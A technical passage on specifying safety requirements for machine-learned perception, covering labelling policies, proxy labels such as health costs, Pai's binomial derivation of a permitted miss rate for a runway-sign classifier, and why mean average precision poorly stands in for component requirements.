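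Salay and Czarnecki claim only that these conditions hold "with high likelihood", and exceptions are easy to find. A mannequin appears to meet the sufficient condition, as does the actor on the poster, and a stilt-walker in a street parade fails the necessary one. Constraints from context can remove some exceptions, for example by ruling out figures inside a shop window. A deeper difficulty, which they call the grounding problem, is that nobody has an exact definition of a leg or a torso either. They suggest a jointed wire-frame figure that a program can fit to the pixels, although such a program still learns partly from examples.

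Other constraints do not need the definition at all. An invariant is a change g to the input that should leave the answer alone:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

If a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one after a tester shifts the image by a pixel, darkens it or adds snow. This requirement is called an invariant. The tester does not have to know whether the object really is a pedestrian, because two different answers reveal a fault. A related requirement, called an equivariant, is that the output change in step with the input. If the picture moves ten pixels to the right, the box around the pedestrian should move with it. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee a correct answer, since a detector that misses every wheelchair user in both sunshine and snow still satisfies the invariant.

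Developers also have to decide how much snow to add to an image, since a blizzard can hide a pedestrian from anybody. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, base the limit on experiments, requiring the model to withstand image changes within the range that people cope with in studies of perception. The limit is then measured rather than guessed, but human eyesight may be too low a standard, since drivers have accidents when they can barely see the road.

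*Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, describes how often models break even obvious constraints. Its example is a set of road videos with 41 possible labels for each object and 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. A traffic light, for instance, cannot be red and green at once, and cannot move. Researchers trained six video-recognition models on the set. Whatever confidence threshold they chose, at least 89 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule. One model labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. The 89 per cent figure includes harmless breaches as well as dangerous ones, so it does not measure risk. Some of the training labels also broke the rules, marking vehicles as both incoming and outgoing. Checking the labels against the rules would have caught these errors before training.

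Giunchiglia and colleagues give an even simpler medical constraint, that a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five. If developers train a separate model for each period, the predictions may violate this constraint. For some patients in UK Biobank, a large British health study, the predicted risk fell as the period grew longer. The constraint holds whichever definition of diabetes the developers use.

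Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) survey this literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and conclude that partial specification is the workable approach. They add that it is hard to establish how much of a specification is enough, and they suggest monitoring in service to cover what it leaves out. The people who label the images must then decide the cases that the constraints leave open.

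### Labelling policies and taxonomies

A labelling policy records those decisions before labelling starts. It contains a short definition and a list of boundary cases, with a ruling and a reason for each. A policy for the crossing might include the following.

| Boundary case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Child riding a scooter | Pedestrian, tagged "scooter" | The car must not hit the child, and the planner needs to allow for a higher speed |
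| Person in a wheelchair | Pedestrian, with the chair inside the box | The front of the chair may enter the road before the person does |
| Person partly hidden by a car | Pedestrian if any part of the body shows | One visible shoulder is reason enough to slow down |
| Person on a poster, or a mannequin | Not a pedestrian, tagged "likeness" | Training needs such examples so that the model learns not to report them |
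| Dark shape that the labeller cannot identify | "Unclear", for a second labeller to review | A guess would become part of the ground truth |

Developers need to watch the last ruling closely. If labellers mark every dim, distant figure as unclear and testers exclude those figures from the count, the model's score rises because the hardest cases are no longer counted.

Labellers can add the tags with little effort at the start, but adding them later takes much more. If a team changes its mind about scooters, the tags let it find and relabel every affected image without searching the whole data set again.

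*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) notes that writing comprehensive guidelines for paid online labellers is often prohibitively expensive, even for concepts that seem simple. When guidelines are incomplete, labellers interpret the concept in different ways. Screening out careless workers does not help, because conscientious workers also disagree, and a project may reject honest work.

A team that cannot foresee the boundary cases can start from a taxonomy, a structured list of the forms a concept takes. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019), Rahimi, Guo and colleagues propose extracting a widely accepted benchmark for a hard-to-specify concept such as "pedestrian", then using it to find gaps in the data set and in the trained model. Suppose the taxonomy lists people who walk, run, sit in wheelchairs, push prams, carry ladders and kneel. If a search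 of 50,000 labelled pedestrians finds 11 in wheelchairs and nobody kneeling, the developers know to collect more examples of both.

A taxonomy drawn from common usage reflects what people usually mean by a word, so it may miss unusual cases that matter for safety. Few people asked to describe a pedestrian would mention a worker kneeling to repair a kerb. But as the list of distinctions grows, the number of combinations increases quickly, and most of them will have few or no images. The hazard analysis can help with both problems by adding rare forms that would be dangerous to miss and showing which distinctions do not affect the vehicle's behaviour.

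### Disagreement between labels

Labels can also change because labellers refine their idea of the category as they see new examples, so the thousandth label may follow a different rule from the first. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a study of how often experts change their labels. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels on 81.7 per cent of the pages (standard deviation 6.8 points), which means each expert changed about 37 labels on average. The change was statistically significant for six of the nine.

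Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the study, rounding the figure to 81 per cent, in their discussion of labels for autonomous systems. The study had nine people sort web pages, so it cannot provide an error rate for drawing boxes around pedestrians, which may be a much easier or harder task. It still illustrates how unstable labels undermine a numerical requirement. A model that reproduced an expert's first set of labels exactly would score about 82 per cent against the second set. It would fail a requirement of 0.93 accuracy, and further training on the first set would not help.

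Kulesza and colleagues tested a remedy in which labellers could sort doubtful items into named groups and decide later. In Amershi's illustration, somebody sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" puts the awkward ones into groups such as "cat poster" and "lions", then moves a whole group once the answer is clear. People who worked this way revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently. However, a team can still label children on scooters the same wrong way every time.

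Some contradictions come from gaps in the sensor data rather than the wording of the policy. Banks and Ashmore imagine a drone that uses its sensors to judge whether it has landed. After a very smooth touchdown on wet ground, the accelerometers may register almost nothing and stray reflections may make the altimeter read high. The readings then look like those of a drone in flight, but the correct label is "landing". No definition of "landing" could separate the two cases using these readings, so the designers would have to add another sensor.

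### An algorithm as the definition of fire

A team can avoid disagreement between people by using a published algorithm to label images. An image then gets the same label every time, at almost no cost, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, one of the fullest published applications of AMLAS. Their design has eight small satellites, each carrying a model that marks burning areas in its images and sends a short text alert to the ground. The table gives the requirements and the source of each figure.

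| System safety requirement | ML safety requirement | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Locate an active wildfire within 200 metres of its true position | Every point the model marks as fire lies less than 6 pixels outside the real fire's boundary | 6 pixels represent 180 metres |
| Identify 95 per cent of all active wildfires that the instrument captures | Identify the presence of a fire that satisfies the Schroeder conditions, for 95 per cent of real fires | FIRMS, an existing alert service based on NASA data, misses 5 per cent |
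| Raise false alerts no more often than the existing service | Report a fire where there is no real active fire at most 52 times a month | Average monthly false alerts from FIRMS |

A robustness requirement extends all three to a list of land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons. The system must also alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, but the team did not make this a requirement for the model because it depends on orbits and communications.

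Two of the figures would mean something different in the planned deployment. Six pixels cover 180 metres in the Landsat-8 images that the team trained on, but only 60 metres at the planned instrument's finest resolution of 10 metres per pixel. The limit of 52 false alerts is based on the whole United States, where FIRMS detects about 5,000 wildfires a month, but the safety case considers deployment only over Oregon. Oregon has far fewer fires, so the model could meet the limit with a much larger proportion of false alerts than the service it has to match.

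The definition of fire also narrowed. The system requirement covers all active wildfires, but the robustness list excludes fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres and fires weaker than the Schroeder conditions. These conditions are thresholds from a published method for finding active fires in Landsat-8 images, based mainly on each pixel's brightness in different infrared bands. If one wildfire in ten were too small or too weak to qualify, a model that found 95 per cent of the rest and none of the excluded fires would find only 85.5 per cent of all wildfires. Every wildfire starts small, so the excluded fires include those at the stage when an early warning would help most.

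Using the algorithm's output as training labels adds a further difficulty. In the project by Hawkins and colleagues, the labels came from an algorithm of this kind, which applied a complex set of conditions to seven spectral bands. Nobody had corrected the labels by hand, and the team expected some intense heat in towns to be wrongly labelled "fire".

Suppose such an algorithm labels 100 places as fires, of which 95 are fires and five are hot factory roofs, and misses ten weak fires. Training on these labels teaches the model to report the roofs and ignore the weak fires. If testers use labels from the same algorithm, a model that copies them perfectly scores 100 per cent on both recall and precision. It has actually found 95 of 105 fires, a recall of about 90 per cent, and five of its 100 reports are false. A better model that also reported the ten weak fires would score worse, because the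 test would count each one as a false alarm. Declaring the weak fires out of scope would remove them from the recall calculation, but the fire service would still get no alert about them.

The wildfire team tested its model on 1,000 image tiles and compared the areas the model marked with the labelled areas. The average overlap was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure measures agreement with calculated labels, so how well it reflects performance on real fires depends on how accurate the calculation was. The team checked some of the labels against visible-light images, found a small amount of error and accepted it as normal for a large data set.

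Later projects separate the two roles more clearly. *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) trains models on Landsat-8 labels from three algorithms, including Schroeder's, but reserves 9,044 hand-annotated images for testing. Its data set also combines the algorithms' labels, accepting a pixel as fire either when all three mark it or when at least two do. Requiring all three to agree removes false fires that only one algorithm marks, but also drops any fire that one of them misses. Neither combination helps if all three mistake the same hot roof for a fire. *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery* (2026) uses Land8Fire, a newer collection with fire labels validated by people. This brings back the cost and inconsistency of human labelling, but testing against those labels can reveal mistakes that the model learnt from the algorithm.

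### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Often no algorithm or labeller can identify the thing of interest, so developers substitute something they can measure. This proxy can be a poor substitute even when the data are accurate and the model predicts the proxy well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for programmes of extra care for people with complex health needs. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, reasoning that sicker people cost more.

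The researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' actual health, using records of diagnoses and test results from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, the level at which the hospital automatically put people forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

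The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The disparity came from the label. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

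They also trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The number of conditions is also a proxy, because it counts only those a doctor has diagnosed, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer on record.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with a second measure of need, separately for each group of patients. Testing the original algorithm against its own label, future cost, would not have revealed it.

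## Deriving a permitted error rate from a risk target

Once a team has defined what a model must recognise, it has to decide how often the model may fail. The wildfire team took its 95 per cent figure from an existing alert service, but a new function may have no such service to draw on, and AMLAS gives no formula for setting a threshold. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai, of the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives the threshold from a safety objective.

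Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area that aircraft must not enter, marked by "No Entry" signs. A neural network classifies each image from a camera on the aircraft as showing a No Entry sign or not. Conventional software counts the positive results and alerts the crew if there are enough of them. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system, which can also apply the brakes. Pai considers only the alert. He assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign.

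### The safety objective

Aviation engineers first assess how much harm a failure could do. If no alert sounds, the aircraft may enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or roll onto a road. But the pilots are also looking for the signs, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted, so the safety assessment classes the failure as minor. This means it causes at most a slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort for passengers or a little more work for the crew. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allows a minor failure a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

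Engineers divide this allowance among the possible causes with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through the combinations of events that could produce it. They allot 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs missed by the learnt component. The assessment assumes four-hour flights with two No Entry signs each, so it halves the figure to 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002. Pai gives this target per taxi operation, which makes sense if the aircraft meets one sign each time it taxis.

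Pai also corrected the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, as if equipment had failed. Pai points out that the alert can fail to sound while all the equipment works, because the model did not recognise the sign.

### Why the model gets 12 images

An alert is useful only if the aircraft can still stop before the sign. Pai keeps the earlier study's figures: a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 m/s), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and detection from at most 85 metres away. He does not repeat the derivation of the window, but the figures fit together as follows:

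- The aircraft travels 46.3 metres while the pilot reacts.
- It travels another 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres while braking.
- The alert must therefore sound at least 66.1 metres from the sign.
- That leaves 18.9 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds.
- At ten images a second, the model receives 12 images in that time.

Small changes to these inputs can almost eliminate the window. If the pilot takes 4 seconds to react, only 3.4 metres remain, enough for two images. If the aircraft brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 6, it needs 86 metres to stop, so even an alert at 85 metres comes too late.

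The reaction time deserves particular scrutiny because the alert is meant for distracted crews. Sammut and Zammit Mangion warn in *Runway Conflict Alerting During Take-Off and Landing* that high workload and threatening situations severely impair reaction times and decisions. They discuss runway conflicts, which are more stressful than ordinary taxiing, but a team using the 3-second figure would still need evidence from crews who were busy with something else.

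### Six hits out of twelve

The software confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so the crew gets no alert if the model misses the sign in 7 or more.

Let p be the chance that the model misses the sign in a single image. If each miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of missing the sign altogether:

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

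Here i is the number of images in which the model misses the sign, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose those images from the 12. Suppose p is 0.1. There are 792 ways to choose 7 images, and each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000000059. Together they come to 0.000047, and the cases with 8 or more misses add 0.000003. The total is about 0.00005, a quarter of the target, so a model that fails on one image in ten would miss about one sign in 20,000.

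The probability reaches the target of 0.0002 when p is about 12.4 per cent. Pai requires an error rate of at most 10 per cent in testing, which means a recall of at least 0.9, and keeps 12.4 per cent as the highest acceptable error rate in use. The gap leaves some room for the model to perform worse in use than in testing.

He reports that the earlier study used a different approximation, which allowed a miss rate of 19 per cent with a threshold of 5 hits. The binomial formula gives that combination a failure probability of about 0.0004, twice the target.

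Pai's own limit on the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of misses in each set of 12 images, is also awkward. The limit is 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses in a set exceed it, although the alert would still sound with six. If testers applied the limit to every set, a model that missed exactly 10 per cent of images at random would exceed it in about 11 per cent of them.

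Requiring several hits makes the permitted miss rate per image surprisingly insensitive to the safety target. If the target were 100 times stricter, at 2 in a million, the highest permitted rate would fall only from 12.4 to about 6 per cent. This assumes that missing the sign in one image does not make the model more likely to miss it in the next.

### Misses that repeat from frame to frame

That assumption is doubtful for consecutive video frames. Between one image and the next, the aircraft moves about 1.5 metres and the sign appears about 2 per cent larger. The sunlight, the rain, the dirt on the lens and the condition of the paint hardly change in 1.2 seconds. The neural network performs the same calculation on each image and keeps no record of earlier ones. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, "Given similar inputs,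 the model will respond consistently." If glare hides the sign from the model in the first image, it will probably also do so in the twelfth.

Models are not always so consistent. The detector that Burton and colleagues described gave different results for a pedestrian in two frames that a person could not tell apart. Counting hits over several images works well against intermittent errors like this, but it does not help with systematic misses, where the model misses the same object in every image.

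Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence does no harm because he does so only to set the requirements. Testers must still check the finished model on real sequences of related images. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the model is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. He concludes that any model that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective, even if its errors are systematic.

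That conclusion holds if testers check all his requirements, because the requirements include the original target of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. A model that meets this target is acceptable whatever the pattern of its errors. The conclusion does not hold if testers check only the requirement on single images.

A calculation that is not in Pai's paper shows how little room there is. Suppose the model misses a fraction q of signs in every image, and misses the others independently in 10 per cent of images. The chance of missing a sign altogether is then:

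P(no alert) = q + (1 − q) × 0.00005

This stays below 0.0002 only if q is below about 0.00015, or one sign in 6,700. At that limit, the average miss rate per image rises from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent, a change far too small to notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

The table extends the calculation to other patterns of error. These figures are also not Pai's.

| Pattern of misses | Average miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
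|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 10% | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| One sign in 1,000 always missed, the rest missed independently in 10% of images | 10.1% | 0.001 | 5 times |
| One sign in 20 seen in heavy rain, with 40% of those images missed and 8.4% of all others | 10% | 0.008 | 40 times |
| One sign in 10 always missed, the rest never | 10% | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the heavy-rain row, the model has some chance of detecting every sign. Its errors are independent within each approach, but they are concentrated in one kind of weather, which is enough to exceed the target by a factor of 40. In the last row, the model has a recall of exactly 0.9 and passes the single-image test.

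Simulations of road vehicles support the concern about consecutive misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a simulated car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not reduce collisions further. How long the vehicle went undetected had a much larger effect. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), researchers made the vehicle ahead disappear from the simulated car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or four images at ten a second. The car collided in 27.3 per cent of motorway runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The disappearances were deliberate, so the collision rate does not indicate how often such crashes would happen in normal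 use.

The most direct remedy is to set the requirement for whole approaches to a sign and count the approaches on which no alert sounds. This takes much more test data, because 12 images from one approach provide only one result. Developers can still use the 10 per cent limit to compare models during training, but meeting it is not evidence that the model meets the safety target.

*The missing link* (2021) offers a way to keep some of the evidence from single frames. Its safety argument for a car's perception system starts with the sequences of errors that could cause harm, such as repeatedly misplacing an oncoming vehicle and so misjudging its speed before a left turn. It then relates the probability of each sequence to errors in single frames, using a separate formula for each set of conditions because rain or snow can make errors occur together. For the runway signs, engineers would need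 separate formulas for glare, rain and darkness, and data to support each one.

A second source of information can catch signs that the model always misses. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a monitor for a car's perception system and notes that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor. On an aircraft, software could compare the satellite navigation position with a map of the No Entry signs. If this check caught nine in ten of the signs that the model always missed, the permitted share of such signs would rise tenfold, to about one in 670. A second camera running the same model would help much less, because glare or faded paint would probably make both miss the sign.

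### Giving software a failure probability

Pai's method breaks with the aviation convention of setting numerical safety objectives only for hardware. Pai explains that the established guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump wears out and fails, but a programming error is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers instead use design assurance levels to set how rigorous the software's development must be. These levels run from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

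A trained model is also fixed, so it may seem odd to treat its errors as chance events. Pai's answer is that the model does not behave randomly but the images it receives vary unpredictably. He defines the failure probability as:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x), summed over all possible images x

Pr(x) is the chance that image x occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets that image wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose low sun makes the model miss the sign on 2 per cent of approaches, and the model is always right on the others. The chance of a miss on a random approach is then 2 per cent, although anyone who knew the sun's position could predict the result.

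A permitted error rate is easier to justify for a learnt model than for conventional software. A program that crashes every 29 February fails on one day in 1,461, but engineers would not accept that as its failure rate, because a programmer can correct the mistake. Developers of a learnt model usually cannot do this. They expect the model to be wrong on some images, and retraining it to correct one error may introduce others.

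The usual software checks are also less informative for a neural network. Testers of conventional code measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A careful process still matters for the data and training, but it cannot establish how often the finished model will miss a sign. The case for departing from the convention is therefore strong, provided that engineers test the probability and do not treat it as a substitute for a careful process.

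The definition has two limits. Nobody knows exactly how often each kind of image will occur, and Pai acknowledges that the mix may change over time, for example if an airport installs new signs. The definition also does not make the errors in a sequence independent. It relies on the model always giving the same answer to the same image, which is why errors tend to repeat.

Regulators have partly moved towards numerical requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to set a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data. It will initially accept learnt components only at level C or below. The FAA is also starting with less critical uses. One early case is a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

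Detailed guidance is still incomplete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework offers only limited help in translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for a learnt component. EASA has proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, and Pai reports that parts of his work have informed it. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development.

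Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try an approach that relies less on a single failure probability. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, their FAA-sponsored study, builds a structured argument around three properties, intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, engineers must show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the product behaves as specified, and that nothing else it does causes unacceptable harm. The study applies this to a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after landing. Such an argument can include evidence that a failure probability leaves out, but engineers would still have to show that the model misses the runway rarely enough.

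### The judgements behind the target

The binomial calculation is exact, but people choose most of the figures that go into it. The severity class affects the target most, and it depends on what the pilot does. *Runway Sign Classifier (RSC) System*, a case study from the Technical University of Munich's Institute of Flight System Dynamics, considers a similar sign detector in three roles. It is at level D when it only informs the pilot, level C when it can make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and level A or B when the aircraft taxis by itself. A missed sign is far more serious when nobody else is looking for it. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) explains that failures of the pilot aid are minor because the pilot still watches the surroundings and controls the aircraft.

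The derivation assumes that the pilot looks for signs herself, which keeps the failure in the minor class, and that she reacts to an alert within 3 seconds, which leaves time for 12 images. If she comes to rely on the alert and looks for signs less often, the minor class is no longer justified. If the aircraft braked automatically, removing the 3-second reaction time would leave time for about 42 images, but the failure would then belong in a more serious class.

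The number of signs per flight mainly affects the permitted share of signs that the model always misses. If the average were four instead of two, the target per sign would fall to 1 in 10,000. The permitted share of signs always missed would fall by two thirds, from 0.00015 to 0.00005, while the permitted miss rate per image would drop only from 12.4 to about 11 per cent. The target also depends on flight length, because the original allowance is per flight hour. For an aircraft that makes one-hour flights and meets two signs on each, reducing the allowance in proportion would give a target of about 0.00005 per sign. A model that missed 10 per cent of images independently would use all of it, leaving no room for systematic misses.

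Someone must also decide how to balance misses against false alarms. The next table shows the effect of requiring 5, 6 or 7 hits. The false-alarm column assumes that the model wrongly reports a sign in 5 per cent of images, that these errors are independent, and that a ten-minute taxi contains 500 separate sets of 12 images with no sign in view. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, and the calculations are not Pai's.

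| Hits needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign if the model misses 10% of images | Chance of a false alarm during a ten-minute taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 0.000003 | 1 in 11 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0.00005 | 1 in 180 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 0.0005 | 1 in 4,000 |

With 5 hits, the model easily meets the target for missed signs, but the crew would hear a false alarm on about one taxi in 11. With 7 hits, false alarms almost disappear, but the model no longer meets the target. Repeated errors also affect this column. For example, a red advertising board that resembles a No Entry sign could trigger an alert every time an aircraft passes it.

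Pai leaves false detections in single images to future work and acknowledges that this makes his current requirements too optimistic. False detections would matter more if the system also applied the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for emergency braking in cars, rates missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than braking unnecessarily, but notes that a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and has no chance to counteract unnecessary braking.

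False alarms could also invalidate the calculation for missed signs, which assumes a 3-second reaction time. Pilots who have heard many needless alerts may check outside before they brake, and one extra second would reduce the window from 12 images to two. The team therefore needs to set a limit on false alarms before it can rely on the 3-second figure.

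## Choosing measures and wording the requirements

A limit of one missed image in ten is unclear until somebody defines a miss. An object detector outputs a box measured in pixels, a label and a confidence score, but the vehicle has to stop a certain number of metres from a real sign. If the detector draws a box around only the lower half of the sign, testers need a rule for whether that counts as a miss. Engineers also need to know how large a distance error the box would cause.

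*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate groups of requirements for perceiving whether an object exists and for perceiving its state, such as its position, partly because ISO 21448 offers little quantitative guidance.

AMLAS leaves a similar gap. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, neither AMLAS nor SACE, its companion method for whole autonomous systems, explains in detail how to define and structure ML safety requirements, assess them, or trace them to the system's needs. Hawkins is first author on both methods, so the criticism comes partly from someone who developed them.

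### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a car that must recognise stop signs. Their reasoning follows much the same steps as the runway-sign example, from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles to a permitted miss rate for each sign, and then to the frames and distance needed for detection. The article does not work through the figures, but arrives at three requirements for the component:

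- It must detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1 per cent in each frame.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These requirements are much clearer than "recognise stop signs", but two of them are still open to interpretation. The 95 per cent could apply to each sign separately or to all the frames in the test set together. If it applies to all the frames together, a detector could pass while never detecting one sign in 20. The false-alarm limit of 1 per cent allows 18 false signs a minute at 30 frames a second, which is tolerable only if the decision software ignores isolated reports.

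Paterson and colleagues then replace all three with one ML safety requirement that the mean average precision for detecting a stop sign be at least 0.90. They reason that this measure combines recall, precision and accuracy of location. Elsewhere, they warn that a single value can rarely define a safe level of performance.

### How mean average precision works

The calculation begins by matching the detector's boxes to the labelled ones. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree:

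IoU = area where the boxes overlap / area they cover together

Suppose the true box is 20 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. They overlap in 300 square pixels and together cover 500, so the IoU is 300/500, or 0.6. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Testers choose a threshold, often 0.5, and count a report as correct if its IoU with a real object reaches that threshold.

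*Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025), a comparison of detectors for farm animals, sets out the remaining steps:

1. List every box the detector produced on the test set, with the most confident first.
2. Go down the list, and after each box calculate the precision and recall so far.
3. Plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. This area is the average precision.

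For example, suppose a test set contains five signs. The detector's first two reports are correct, the third is false, the fourth and fifth are correct, and it never finds the last sign. Precision stands at 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8 after the four correct reports. Each of them adds a fifth to recall, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 5, or 0.71. (Some versions smooth the curve first and give slightly different results.)

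Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over several kinds of object, several IoU thresholds, or both. The stop-sign requirement concerns one kind of object and does not state an IoU threshold, but the choice of threshold or thresholds can change the score a great deal. A detector that finds every sign, reports nothing else and draws boxes with an IoU of 0.72 scores 1.00 at a threshold of 0.5. The same detector scores 0.50 when the figure is averaged over the ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, another common convention, because its boxes pass at only five of them.

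### What a score of 0.90 permits

The next table tests the translation with three invented detectors. The calculations, which do not come from Paterson and colleagues, assume that the car acts on every report and that, in the last two rows, false reports are spread evenly through the confidence ranking.

| Test set and results | Average precision (at least 0.90) | Sign frames detected (at least 95%) | Empty frames with a false sign (under 1%) |
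|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without; 900 signs found, no false reports | 0.90, passes | 90%, fails | 0%, passes |
| 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without; 950 signs found, 50 false reports | 0.90, passes | 95%, passes | 5%, fails |
| 1,000 frames with a sign and 100,000 without; 950 signs found, 900 false reports | 0.49, fails | 95%, passes | 0.9%, passes |

The first detector has perfect precision up to 90 per cent recall and finds none of the remaining signs, so the area under its curve is exactly 0.90. It passes the ML requirement but misses twice as many signs as the component requirement allows. The second finds enough signs but reports false ones five times as often as allowed. The third meets both component requirements for detection but fails the ML requirement badly, because ordinary driving includes many more frames without a stop sign than with one.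 Even a low rate of false reports therefore produces enough of them to reduce precision substantially.

The score also does not depend on the confidence threshold at which the car acts. Moving the false report in the five-sign example to the bottom of the list raises the average precision from 0.71 to 0.80, the same as if the detector had never made that report. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) shows the same effect for a detector of growths in medical scans, where false reports ranked below all the correct ones left average precision unchanged. Average precision was also unstable for rare classes in that study. With five or fewer real examples, swapping two reports in the ranking could change it by more than 0.2.

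Average precision is useful for comparing models while developers are still choosing a threshold. A deployed detector needs a fixed threshold, and a safety requirement should apply at that threshold. For example, *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, chose the threshold for each model that gave the best result on a validation set, using a score that weights recall above precision. It then kept that threshold fixed for the final test.

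Paterson and colleagues partly protect their example from these problems. They compare misses and false alarms directly when choosing among finished models, and they check all three component requirements again on the car's hardware. With both checks, a poorly chosen mAP limit mainly wastes effort by rejecting good models and passing bad ones to the next stage. A safety case that relied on the mAP result alone would not support the claim that the detector meets its component requirements.

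### Box overlap and distance in metres

Location is harder to translate because the detector in the example outputs the corners of a box in the image but no distance. One way to estimate distance is to use the size of the box. An object twice as far away looks half as tall, so a box that is too large makes the sign seem too near. The table shows the result for a sign 80 metres away when the predicted box has the right shape and centre but the wrong size. These figures also don't come from the article.

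| IoU | If the box is too large, the sign appears at | If the box is too small, the sign appears at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57 m, or 23 m too near | 113 m, or 33 m too far |
| 0.75 | 69 m, or 11 m too near | 92 m, or 12 m too far |
| 0.90 | 76 m, or 4 m too near | 84 m, or 4 m too far |
| 0.97 | 79 m, or 1.2 m too near | 81 m, or 1.2 m too far |

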